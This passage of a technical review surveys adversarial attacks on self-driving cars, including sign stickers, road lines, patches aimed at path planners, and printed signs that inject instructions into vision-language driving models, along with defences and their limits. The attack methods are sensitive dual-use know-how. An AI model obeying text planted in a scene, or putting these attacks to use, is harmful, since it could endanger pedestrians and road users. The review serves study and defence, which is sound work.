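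The formula also doesn't account for how many detections a system needs before it memorizes a sign. At 20 frames a second, a one-second chance contains 20 frames. If the pattern hides the sign in 80% of them, the detector still finds it in about four. A system that needs only one detection would memorize the sign almost every time, while one that needs twenty in a row would almost never memorize it. The formula uses 80% for both systems. It is a reasonable way to compare attacks, but its percentages are rough estimates of what a particular car would do.

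### Why memory can't be the whole explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks failed on cars. Their formula gives an average success rate of 12.6% when the attacks transfer to other detectors, which they consider fairly close to the 6.67% they found on the cars.

The results for individual cars don't fit this explanation well. Car 1 resisted all six attacks in all 18 runs, although it had no memory for stop signs and should have been the easiest to fool if memory were the main protection. Car 2 had the memory but was the only car that any attack fooled. The two patterns that fooled it must have kept its detector from registering the sign for almost the entire approach, so the car had nothing to memorize.

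The scoring may explain part of car 1's resistance. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any point before passing it, even if the display was brief. The same rule applied to car 2, so it can't explain the difference between the two cars.

A simpler explanation is that the cars' detectors differ from each other and from the public models, so most patterns don't transfer at all. Car 2's detector might resemble the public ones, or its designers might have made it slow to report stop signs to avoid false alarms. Wang and colleagues raise the second possibility, and also suggest that manufacturers may be slow to adopt newer detectors. Cars 3 and 4 had the memory and resisted every attack, but they might have resisted them without it.

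One could separate the two causes by parking a car at several distances from an altered sign and then driving past the place where the sign had stood, as in the memory test. If the car memorizes the sign from every distance, the attack fails because the pattern doesn't transfer. If it does so from only one or two, the attack fails because of the memory.

The low speed also helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so it has seven times as many chances to memorize the sign. For a hiding attack with x = 0.8, a detection distance of 30 metres and a memorization time of one second, the formula gives a success rate of 5% at 5 mph and 61% at 30 mph. The less independent the chances are, the less speed changes the result. The researchers drove slowly because of the car park's speed limit, and the attacks might have done better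 on a road.

### The display is not the brakes

The study judged every attack by what appeared on the dashboard and did not test whether a car braked for a stop sign or changed speed for a limit. McAfee had switched its project from stop signs to speed limits because it believed cars did not yet use stop signs for functions such as braking. If a car only displays signs to its driver, an attack that hides a sign leaves the driver as well informed as in a car without sign recognition.

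The display test is too strict a measure of attacks on cars that brake for stop signs. If an attack delays detection until the car can no longer stop in time, the test still counts it as a failure because the car eventually displays the sign. The redesigned attacks in the 2023 simulation aimed to cause this delay, but Wang and colleagues did not try them on the four cars, because nobody had shown that they transfer to other detectors. The display test suits speed limits better, since a car only needs to have read the limit by the time it reaches the sign.

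The four-car test also left out stickers that make a car misread a sign, the kind of attack that McAfee and Morgulis et al. used. Memory could help or hinder these attacks, depending on what the car does when it reads the same sign differently as it approaches. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, but if a later reading replaces the first, an attack on a speed limit has to work close to the sign.

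### False signs on cars, 2024–2025

If memory helps appearing attacks as much as the formulas suggest, false signs should succeed on real cars much more often than attacks that hide real signs. Wang and colleagues mention one earlier test, from 2024, in which a false sign worked on a single Tesla model. In November 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reported tests on the sign recognition of two leading car brands. Its false stop signs and speed limit signs, designed with the help of a text-to-image model, had an overall success rate of 97% across different sign positions.

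In the paper's tests with a separate camera and YOLO v5, the false stop sign, on a poster 60 centimetres square, worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The false 5 km/h sign worked in at least 96.6% of frames in all three conditions. The paper argues that spatial memorization could make the false stop sign certain to succeed even at night. By the formula, five independent chances at 47.8% would give a 96% success rate, but a pattern that fails for most of an approach at night will probably fail at several of these chances together.

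The gap between 97% for false signs and 6.67% for hidden ones matches the expected effect of the memory, but it's weak evidence that the memory caused it, because the two studies used different patterns and the newer ones transfer unusually well. In a digital test on eight detectors without memory, the 2025 false stop sign worked in 82.7% of cases on average, compared with 17.0% for Zhao and colleagues' version. The two studies also share researchers, so a test by a separate group would add more than another by the same team.

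## Driving models that plan directly from images, 2019–2026

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained model that turns camera images into a planned path or a steering command. It may have no sign label to display, whereas Wang and colleagues could see the results of their attacks on production cars on the dashboard. Many end-to-end models learn by copying human driving, so one that stops at stop signs does so because the drivers in its training data did.

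### One model in place of the chain

A single model has no separate tracker or planner that might stop an error, and an attacker can search directly for a pattern that changes the car's planned path. The pattern doesn't have to look like a sign, a lane line or any other recognizable object.

The single model also leaves other software fewer places to catch the error. Software can check a record that reads "speed limit 45" against a stored map, but a path that drifts to the left contains no record of a sign to check. Designers can still have software check the path itself, for instance against obstacles that the lidar has measured.

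Planning directly from images can also make some attacks harder. A sticker on one sign may hardly affect the planned path, because the path, unlike the sign's label, depends on the whole image, including the road edges and other cars.

It is unclear how many cars on public roads work this way. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) write that commercial systems increasingly use generative planners, a recent type of end-to-end model, and they name Waymo and Nvidia. But the Waymo paper they cite is about predicting how road users will move, and the Nvidia paper is about producing synthetic driving data, so neither is evidence of how a car in service plans its own path.

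### Black lines on a simulated road

Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, attacked two models that come with the CARLA simulator. Both use the image from a forward camera to set the steering, throttle and brake. One had learned by imitating human driving in the simulator, and the other by trial and error from rewards. The researchers used plain black lines on the road because these resemble tyre marks and would confuse few human drivers, though they did not test this on people.

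The researchers could not use gradients in the usual way, because a line's effect depends on how the car moves over the following seconds. Instead, they drew a line on the simulated road, let the model drive over it, and recorded whether the car entered the opposite lane, left the road or hit something. Then they moved or rotated the line and tried again. They also tried pairs of parallel lines and varied the gap between them too.

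Some of the patterns caused infractions in both models. Pairs of lines were more effective than single lines, and the imitation model was less affected than the one trained on rewards. The car was much more likely to leave the road or crash on right turns than on straight roads or left turns.

Later that year, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, searched a larger set of patterns, in which the two lines no longer had to be parallel. Testing every pattern at the same resolution would take 12,960 simulated drives for each stretch of road. At 20 to 40 seconds a drive, that is three to six days on one simulator, though the paper's estimate is 45 days.

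They used Bayesian optimisation to reduce the number of drives. This method uses the results so far to predict the score of every untried pattern, along with how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the pattern with the highest expected improvement:

expected improvement = average of max(0, f(δ) − best score so far)

Here f(δ) is the score that pattern δ would get. Suppose the best score so far is 10. A pattern that will almost certainly score 10.5 has an expected improvement of 0.5. A pattern that is equally likely to score 6 or 14 has an expected improvement of 2, so the search tests it first, even though its average score is lower.

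The choice of score turned out to matter a great deal. An obvious choice is the sum of the steering angles while the pattern is in view, since a car that keeps steering left will leave its lane. But the imitation model often corrects itself, because its training included drives from randomly shifted starting positions. If the car steers right by 0.3 for ten frames and then left by 0.3 for ten frames, the sum is zero, the same as if it had driven straight. Boloor and colleagues got better results by comparing each steering angle θₜ with the angle in the same frame of a drive without the attack:

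maximise Σₜ | θₜ(attack) − θₜ(no attack) |

In the example, this gives 6 instead of 0. They also tried the distance between the attacked and normal paths. The table shows the share of 600 drives in which the imitation model's car entered the opposite lane or crashed.

| Score that the search maximised | Left turn: opposite lane / crash | Straight road: opposite lane / crash | Right turn: opposite lane / crash |
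|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 24.5% / 9.5% |
| Distance from normal path | 35.4% / 0% | 76.2% / 2.5% | 40.2% / 24.0% |
| Difference in steering angles | 99.8% / 0% | 77.3% / 7.5% | 100% / 95.2% |

These percentages partly reflect how efficient the search was, because once it found a pattern that worked, it tried many similar ones. They are not the chance that an arbitrary black line causes a crash. The straight road looks almost immune with the first score, but this is partly because the search was weak. With the third score, the car entered the opposite lane in most drives there, although crashes were still much rarer than on right turns.

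To find out why right turns were so vulnerable, the researchers traced the network's strongest internal responses back to the pixels that caused them. On a normal right turn, they followed the curve of the double yellow line, and the model steered right by 0.58 on the simulator's scale. With the black lines on the road, the strongest responses came from those lines, and the model steered left by 0.18. The responses resembled those for a kerb on an ordinary left turn, where the model steered left by 0.24. Boloor and colleagues suggest that the model treated the lines as a kerb and steered away from it. This explanation is plausible, but they compared only one frame for each case.

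They also tried to send the car down a different road without any infraction for a monitor to detect. At each junction, the imitation model receives a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The researchers recorded the steering angles for the direction they wanted, then searched for lines that made the model reproduce those angles while it was still receiving the original command. The car went straight instead of turning right in 25.9% of attempts, and instead of turning left in 23.7%. It turned left instead of right in only 1.4%, and never turned left when the command was to go straight.

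These tests were closed-loop, unlike the sign tests of the time. Thick black lines should also survive distance and blur better than the fine patterns on many altered signs. But nobody painted the lines on a real road for these studies, and the models were small networks that drove by camera alone.

### Planners that choose from a list of paths

More recent planners often choose a path from a list. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four such planners, all public research models. DiffusionDrive starts with 20 typical paths and refines them in two steps. The other three are versions of a planner called GTRS, which choose from 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 ready-made paths. In each planner, a part of the network called the scoring head uses the camera images to score every path, and the planner returns the highest-scoring path. None of the four separately checks whether that path is safe.

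Suppose braking behind a truck scores 4.1 and keeping speed scores 3.9. An attacker only has to change the difference by a little over 0.2 to make the car keep its speed. The truck may still be perfectly recognisable in the image.

A choice of the highest score gives the attacker no gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves the choice the same. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replace it, during the search only, with a weighted average of all the paths:

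average path = Σᵥ wᵥ · τᵥ, where wᵥ = exp(β·ℓᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(β·ℓᵤ)

Here τᵥ is path number v and ℓᵥ is its score. If β is large, the top-scoring path gets nearly all the weight. The average changes smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects it. The search then changes the pixels to increase a weighted sum of how far the car drives straight ahead, how far it drifts sideways, and how abruptly it brakes.

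These aims partly conflict. Removing the braking term increased collisions for three of the four planners, while removing the term for driving ahead reduced them for all four.

#### Changes to the camera image inside the car

In the digital tests, the attacker edits the front camera's image before it reaches the planner, calculating a new change for every frame. Each pixel value changes by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The attacker needs access to the car's electronics and the planner's weights, so the tests measure how weak the planner is rather than what someone could do from the roadside.

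| Planner | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, digital attack | Off-road, no attack | Off-road, digital attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 3.5% | 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

An attack that only disturbed the network's internal description of the image had much less effect, leaving DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0%. As with the black lines, attacks worked best when they targeted the car's movement.

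#### Patches on the vehicle ahead

Bouzidi and colleagues tested what they call a physical patch attack by pasting the patch into recorded camera images, and never printed it. They placed it over the nearest vehicle, 5 to 10 metres away, at half the width and half the height of the vehicle's outline. They varied its size and angle during the search, as in expectation over transformation.

The researchers first report results for a single recorded drive. The percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the results come from only 12 scenes. If so, each planner had one or two collisions without the patch and three or four with it. No planner left the road, and they conclude that patches mainly cause frontal collisions. Their larger test covers half of the benchmark's test drives.

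| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, designed patch | Off-road, no patch | Off-road, designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

In this test, the cars left the road about as rarely as they did without a patch. The random patches covered the same area but caused few extra collisions, so hiding part of the vehicle does not explain the effect. Perhaps the designed patch mainly affects forward movement because it sits on the object the car should brake for.

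GTRS-DP was barely affected, although it had the highest collision rate under the digital attack. The patch quadrupled GTRS-Dense's collision rate, but collisions were still rare.

A patch has to work in many scenes and can alter only a small part of each image. The small area probably limits the attack more. In another digital test, the researchers applied the same change to the whole front image in every scene. DiffusionDrive's car still collided in 34.7% of scenes, compared with 44.3% when they calculated a new change for each frame. GTRS-DP's car collided in 44.7%, far more often than with any patch.

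The collision rates are a better guide than the paper's "attack success rate", which counts any fall in a combined driving score. On that measure, the designed patch succeeded in 51% to 69% of cases and a random patch in 42% to 55%.

Even those results probably overstate the danger from a printed patch. The researchers designed a patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive, so the attacker had already seen every scene. The test was also not closed-loop, because the planner produced one path from one set of images and a simulation moved the car along it. A real planner would get new images several times a second. The test can't show whether it would then correct the path before the collision or whether the patch would keep working as the car got closer.

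Digital changes designed for one planner had almost no effect on planners from a different family, though they had some effect between versions of GTRS, which share the same image network. An attacker who doesn't know a carmaker's planner would probably do much worse than the results in these tables.

### Signs that give the car an instruction

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. These models are attractive partly because they might handle unusual situations that driving data rarely covers. But they can also read text in the scene, so an attacker can place a written instruction there.

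*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DriveLM, a driving method that gives a model images from six cameras and asks it a series of questions about what is in the scene, how it will change and what the car should do. The researchers ran DriveLM on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. They digitally inserted signs into street photographs from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and chose scenes in which a wrong decision could lead to a collision.

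A sign with the right words on it doesn't always work. In one example, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car and the sign read "Proceed". GPT-4o correctly decided to stop. When the researchers slightly changed the colours of the sign and kept the same word, it decided to proceed. They therefore searched for the words and the colours together:

maximise, over the words and colours, the number of images for which the model's answer = the attacker's chosen action

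The search has two stages:

1. A separate language model suggests short phrases. The researchers try each one in plain, high-contrast colours, report the results back to the language model and ask for another phrase. This produces a short list.
2. An optimiser picks phrases from the list and colours for the letters and background at random, tests them, and keeps the best combinations. It then favours similar combinations in the next round and repeats the process.

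The attacker needs no access to the model's weights but must be able to query the model and know the questions the driving system sends it. In a comparison limited to signs with instructions to proceed, signs from the full search worked on GPT-4o 84.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% for signs with plain colours and 58.3% for signs with optimised colours and a random phrase from the list. For InternVL the figures were 55.2%, 50.6% and 43.1%, so colour made much less difference.

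On the images used in the search, the signs succeeded in 81.8% of tests on GPT-4o and 54.7% on InternVL across all the chosen actions. Burbano and colleagues also tested the signs on new street images.

| Model | Chosen action without a sign, new images | Chosen action with the sign, new images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The effect on GPT-4o is very large and did not depend on having seen the images beforehand. The InternVL result is much weaker than it first appears, because that model already gave the unsafe answer in a third of tests without a sign, and both of its rates varied by about 15 percentage points.

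### Obeying a sign and misreading one

The model reads the words on these signs correctly but mistakenly treats a piece of paper held up by a stranger as an instruction to follow. The signs therefore do not quite fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, such as a sticker that makes software misidentify a stop sign. Security researchers call the method indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text reaches the model through the material it examines instead of through its user.

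A model under attack may describe the scene accurately and still choose a dangerous action. In one test, GPT-4o braked for pedestrians when there was no attack. With the attacker's sign in view, it chose to turn left towards people who were crossing. Its stated reason was that the traffic signal and road markings indicated a left turn. It still identified the pedestrians and vehicles in its answers to the other questions. Checking whether the model has detected the pedestrians would therefore not reveal this error, but checking whether its planned path crosses theirs might.

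In another example, GPT-4o recognised a genuine stop sign and recommended stopping, but with the attacker's sign nearby it recommended a left turn. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples. Passers-by who can't read the language might not realise that the sign is meant for the car.

The researchers then printed the signs and tested them with a small robot car. Another robot stood in its way, so the correct decision was to stop. They put the sign either on the other robot or beside the route, and took photographs with different positions and lighting. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4.3% of the photographs. This rose to 87.8% with the sign on the other robot and 92.5% with the sign beside the route. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the other robot and 42.1% with it beside the route.

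In one of these tests, GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then cited the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward". A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the danger did at least appear in the text GPT-4o produced before its decision.

These rates measure answers to photographs, not collisions between the robots. The paper's only closed-loop figure comes from a simulated drone, which landed on an unsafe roof in 92% of runs when a sign there labeled it safe.

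An ordinary patch without words worked poorly against a vision-language model. In the drone landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time against a third model, LLaVA, and one covering 64% succeeded only 40% of the time. Burbano and colleagues think the model's step-by-step reasoning makes it harder to force a particular answer with a meaningless pattern, whereas a written instruction works through that reasoning.

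### Do results on research models apply to real cars?

None of these experiments attacked a system that drives on public roads. This is a serious objection to applying the black-line and patch results to such systems. The models in the 2019 tests were simple even compared with those in cars on sale, and the 2026 attack hardly transferred between planners with different designs. In the earlier test on four production cars, most attacks designed on public sign detectors failed completely, and there is no obvious reason why a path planner would be easier to attack without access to its model.

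The objection also applies to the text attack, but for a different reason. Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models not tuned for driving. They justify this by saying that commercial autonomous vehicles allow such models, but they cite an autopilot for drones. They add that tuning for driving would not by itself remove the weakness, which they leave to future work. A carmaker could also use a vision-language model only to advise a separate planner, and then a sign that misled the model would not necessarily affect how the car drove.

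Even so, the text attack seems more likely than the others to work on an unfamiliar system, because it relies on the meaning of words, which different models share, whereas the pixel patterns rely on details of one network. The researchers tested transfer to new images but not from one model to another. They found that GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL, and attribute this to its better reading of text. If they are right, a more capable model could be more vulnerable, at least until its developers train it to distinguish which signs to obey.

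A driverless car can't ignore writing. Road workers use hand-held signs to direct traffic past an obstruction, and the car has to follow them even when they contradict the lane markings.

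## Defences and how they have held up, 2017–2026

Designers can protect a self-driving car by training its vision model differently, masking or checking the image, or comparing the model's output with other evidence in the car. They can't make the car treat every road sign as unreliable, because it has to obey them.

Old attack patterns are a weak test of any of these defences, because almost any change to a model or an image will disturb a pattern computed for the original. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

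### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal parameters θ to reduce its average error on clean images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst altered version of each image instead:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed d of J(θ, x + d, y) ]

In adversarial training, the software first attacks the current model to find a damaging change d for each image in a training batch. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the model gives the altered images their true labels, and repeats the process with the next batch. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation, but the finished model runs no slower in the car.

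*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* calls adversarial training the most widely used defence, but notes that it reduces accuracy on clean images (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026).

Adversarial training protects a model only against the kinds of changes that the designer allows during training. Designers commonly limit the change in each pixel value to 8 on a scale of 255. A black sticker on a white part of a sign changes the pixels it covers by about 30 times that limit and leaves the rest of the sign unchanged, so a model trained under the limit has had no training on such changes.

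Training against stickers needs to allow any change to a few pixels and none to the rest. Raising the limit on how much every pixel can change doesn't work, because with a limit of half the scale, an attacker could turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no model could tell the signs apart.

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) proposes a set of attacks in which the attacker places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern. The paper acknowledges that real alterations need not be rectangular. For example, a rectangle that enclosed one of Ji and colleagues' thin edge patches would cover the whole sign.

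An attacker can also repeat the search against the retrained model. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on the camera's lens produces a streak of light in the image, which shifts the model's distance estimates. The paper reports that adversarial training failed to stop this attack once the search ran against the retrained model.

### Training with written descriptions

In August 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues described a way to train sign classifiers without any adversarial examples. They had a vision-language model describe each sign in a sentence that covered its shape, colours and symbols. A second model turned these descriptions, and the names of the signs, into lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The classifier then learned from three errors together:

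total error = ordinary error + λ · (mismatch with the description) + μ · (mismatch with the similarity of names)

The second term pushes the classifier's internal features for a picture towards the description of the correct sign. The third gives partial credit for signs with similar names, so mistaking "speed limit 50" for "speed limit 60" counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "no entry". The researchers discard the text and the extra network after training, so the method adds no delay in the car.

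They tested four networks on German and US signs. The table gives the accuracy on German signs before and after the change in training.

| Network | Clean signs | Signs with simulated shadows | Signs with RP2 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% → 99.99% | 61.4% → 73.9% | 50.4% → 54.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1% → 99.99% | 56.7% → 65.9% | 55.3% → 60.4% |
| Swin-T | 99.5% → 99.99% | 71.1% → 74.4% | 66.9% → 69.1% |
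| ViT-B/16 | 99.0% → 99.99% | 68.1% → 76.3% | 58.9% → 60.8% |

The method helped least against patches, and the retrained networks still misread 31% to 45% of the patched German signs. Four quite different networks all reached 99.99% on clean signs, which is odd, so another group should repeat the measurement.

The content of the descriptions seems to matter. Training ResNet-18 with irrelevant text lowered its accuracy on shadowed signs by 6.4 percentage points instead of raising it by 12.5. The researchers also compared the method with nine simpler defences, but not with adversarial training. Each of the nine reduced accuracy in at least one test. Image compression, for example, raised ResNet-18's accuracy on patched German signs by 8.7 points but lowered Swin-T's by 9.0.

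The researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Testing four networks at each distance gave 16 readings per training method. With ordinary training, 6 were correct, compared with 12 with the new method. But all the readings came from one altered sign, and the longest distance was far shorter than a car's stopping distance at ordinary road speeds.

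The patches were also designed for other models, so the improvement is evidence only of resistance to transferred attacks. MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not test attacks designed for the defended networks, which they left to future work.

### Covering the patch without finding it

Another approach is to find the patch and cover it before classifying the sign. If a trained model locates the patch, an attacker can try to design one that fools this model too. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this problem by covering every part of the image in turn.

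Suppose the image is 224 pixels square and the designer expects a patch of at most 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. On a 75-centimetre stop sign that fills the picture, this is a sticker about 11 centimetres square. The mask moves across the image in steps of s pixels, and to leave no gap it must have a width of at least

mask width = patch width + s − 1

With steps of 33 pixels, the mask must be 64 pixels wide. Six positions across and six down then ensure that at least one of the 36 masks completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

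Now suppose a sticker makes the classifier read the stop sign as "speed limit 45":

1. The software makes 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and classifies them all. If they all get the same label, it accepts that label.
2. Here, 34 copies come out as "speed limit 45" and two, in which the mask covers the sticker, come out as "stop". The software examines each copy that disagrees with the majority.
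3. It takes one of the "stop" copies and adds a second mask in each of the 36 positions. The first mask already hides the sticker, so all 36 results are "stop", and the software accepts "stop".
4. If no minority label passes this second round, the software accepts the majority label.

An attacker might design the sticker so that the software reads one of the other copies as "yield". In the second round, one of the added masks would cover the sticker, and the software would read that copy as "stop". Because the results would disagree, the software would reject "yield".

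The guarantee requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A patch of the expected size then can't produce a wrong answer. The first-round predictions can't all agree on a wrong label, because one mask covers the patch and gives the correct one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks also covers the patch and gives the correct label. The software can't fall back on a wrong majority label, because the correct label would already have passed the second round. The guarantee doesn't depend on the patch's pattern, so it also covers attackers who know the defence completely.

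Xiang and colleagues counted how many labelled test images met the requirement. The table shows their results for ViT, a standard network, on one dataset with 1,000 kinds of object and another with ten.

| Size of one square patch | Guaranteed correct, 1,000 kinds | Guaranteed correct, ten kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 62.1% | 96.4% |
| 3% | 59.0% | 95.3% |
| 8% | 46.1% | — |
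| 25% | 20.5% | — |

For a 2% patch, the defence reduced accuracy on the larger collection's clean images from 84.8% to 83.9%. The guaranteed share is a minimum, since an attack may fail on some of the other images. But the check needs the true label, so a car can't use it to find out whether the guarantee holds for the sign in front of it.

Xiang and colleagues did not test road signs. A stop sign should do well because its red octagon remains recognizable under two masks. But on a 75-centimetre speed limit sign, two masks, each about 21 centimetres wide, could hide most of both digits. The classifier would then fail the check even if the sign had no sticker.

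The stickers in earlier attacks also covered more than 2% of the sign, and Zhao and colleagues covered 20–25% of a stop sign with several pieces. Defending against several patches requires combinations of masks, which weakens the guarantee. It held for 63.2% of 500 images from the larger collection against one 2% patch, but for only 45.8% against two 1% patches. The guarantee no longer applies if the designer underestimates the patch's size.

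The defence took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks, during which a car at 25 mph travels 7.5 metres. With fewer masks, it took 79 milliseconds, but the guaranteed share fell to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest applying it to only some frames, which seems reasonable for a sign that stays in view for several seconds. An attacker might still slow it down with a pattern that makes many masked copies disagree, which could force the software to run nearly 1,300 classifications instead of 36. The researchers describe a variant that avoids this, but it is less accurate on clean images.

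Masking needs a detector to find and crop the sign first, so it can't help when a hiding attack stops the detector from finding the sign. A shadow or projection that covers most of the sign is too large to mask.

### Recognising a disturbed camera image

Some defences only warn of an attack. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, February 2026) describes a detector of this kind for end-to-end driving models. Many earlier methods check a model's bounding boxes or confidence scores, which end-to-end models may not provide. AD² needs only images from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two successive moments. It checks for disagreements between the cameras and for sudden changes over time.

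AD² is a detector trained to recognise three attacks. One uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, another uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips, and the third edits the digital image to create ghost objects. In the CARLA simulator, AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each.

That result offers limited reassurance because AD² had trained on the same three attacks, though on a different route. The test included 1,780 clean samples, and a false alarm rate as high as about 0.17% could still have produced no false alarms among them. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could make a safe stop after an alarm, but frequent unnecessary stops would also be dangerous.

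AD² is also poorly suited to detecting stickers, which were not part of the test. A sticker is a physical object, so it looks much the same to every camera and changes smoothly as the car approaches. It therefore creates none of the inconsistencies between images that the detector relies on.

Sahu and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, AD². They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks are possible, citing Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. But they argue that sound or electromagnetic signals precise enough to fool AD² would be hard to produce. That may be true of those attacks, but a printer can reproduce a pattern much more precisely.

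The same study tested two driving models on one simulated route and scored each out of 100 for progress and safety. When the attack blurred every eleventh frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 36, while Interfuser, which includes a separate safety controller, scored 70. But without any attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously, with low speeds and unnecessary stops, that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. It scored higher under some attacks than without one, so a single route is not enough to measure the controller's benefit.

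### Checks over time and against a map

A car can also check whether its readings make sense over time. An object that the software labels "person" should not move at 50 km/h. A road sign doesn't move, so the main clue is a label that changes as the car approaches. If the car reads "stop" from 40 metres and "speed limit 45" from 20, at least one reading is wrong.

Checking that a sign gets the same label over several frames helps against attacks that work for only part of the approach, including brief projections. It also delays recognition, because the car has to wait for more frames before it accepts a sign. At 35 mph, a car travels almost 8 metres while its camera captures ten frames at 20 a second. An adaptive attacker would look for a pattern that gives the same wrong label throughout the approach. Some production cars remember signs they have detected, which incidentally protects against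 hiding attacks but also preserves false signs.

A stored map can make up for a hidden or misread sign, and no pattern on the sign can change the map, even if the attacker knows the car uses one.

A car that always relies on its map would ignore temporary signs and any permanent sign put up since the map was last updated. Road workers may put up a lower speed limit in the morning and remove it in the afternoon, and police may place a stop sign at a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Drivers have to obey these signs, but a map from the previous week won't include them.

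The car could instead follow either the map or the camera, whichever is more restrictive. It would stop for a hidden sign that the map records and for a temporary sign that only the camera detects, but it would also stop for an attacker's fake stop sign. The planner could look for cones or other evidence of roadworks before it accepts an unexpected sign, but an attacker could fake these too.

### What lidar can and can't confirm

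Lidar measures the distance to a surface by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. The red paint, white letters and any sticker on a stop sign are all at almost the same distance, so lidar measures a flat board whatever is painted or stuck on it.

The strength of the returning light also varies with the surface, but the measurements are too far apart to make out much writing. Pulses 0.1 degrees apart land about 7 centimetres apart on a sign 40 metres away, so a 75-centimetre sign gets a grid of roughly ten by ten points. That might be enough to suggest an octagon, which would support a "stop" reading, but it is much too coarse to distinguish 35 from 85.

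Lidar is more useful for confirming that an obstacle is solid. It can show, for example, that an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road is flat. Carmakers combine sensors, assuming that an attacker can't fool all of them at once.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged this assumption with an object whose shape affects both how it looks to the camera and where the laser pulses land, so one object can attack both sensors. The researchers had to search for a shape that misled the camera and lidar software at the same time.

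Lidar software often divides the space around the car into cells and summarises the points in each. When a small change in an object's shape moves a point across a cell boundary, the summary jumps, so it provides no usable gradient. Cao and colleagues found a way around this and a similar problem in simulating the sensors. They then 3D-printed the object and recorded it with a real camera and lidar. They report that the attack worked from different positions and transferred between methods of combining the sensors' data.

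One adaptive attack targets sensor fusion itself, using a printed object to make the system miss an obstacle rather than altering a sign. Such an object is harder to make and place unnoticed than a sticker, but the attack shows that two sensors do not provide independent evidence if both depend on the shape of the same object.

### Stripes and paired cameras

Some vehicles measure distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them:

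distance = focal length · gap between the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 20 centimetres apart, a shift of 10 pixels means that the object is 20 metres away. The software finds the shift by comparing small areas of the two images and choosing the best match. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns interfere with this. Let C(x, h) be the mismatch at point x for a shift of h pixels. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then for any whole number n

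C(x, h) ≈ C(x, h + n·s)

If the stripes on an object 20 metres away repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels matches as well as the correct shift of 10. The software may then place the object 10 metres away.

In September 2026, researchers reported projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Ordinary stripes, such as those on a fence, can cause the same error without an attacker.

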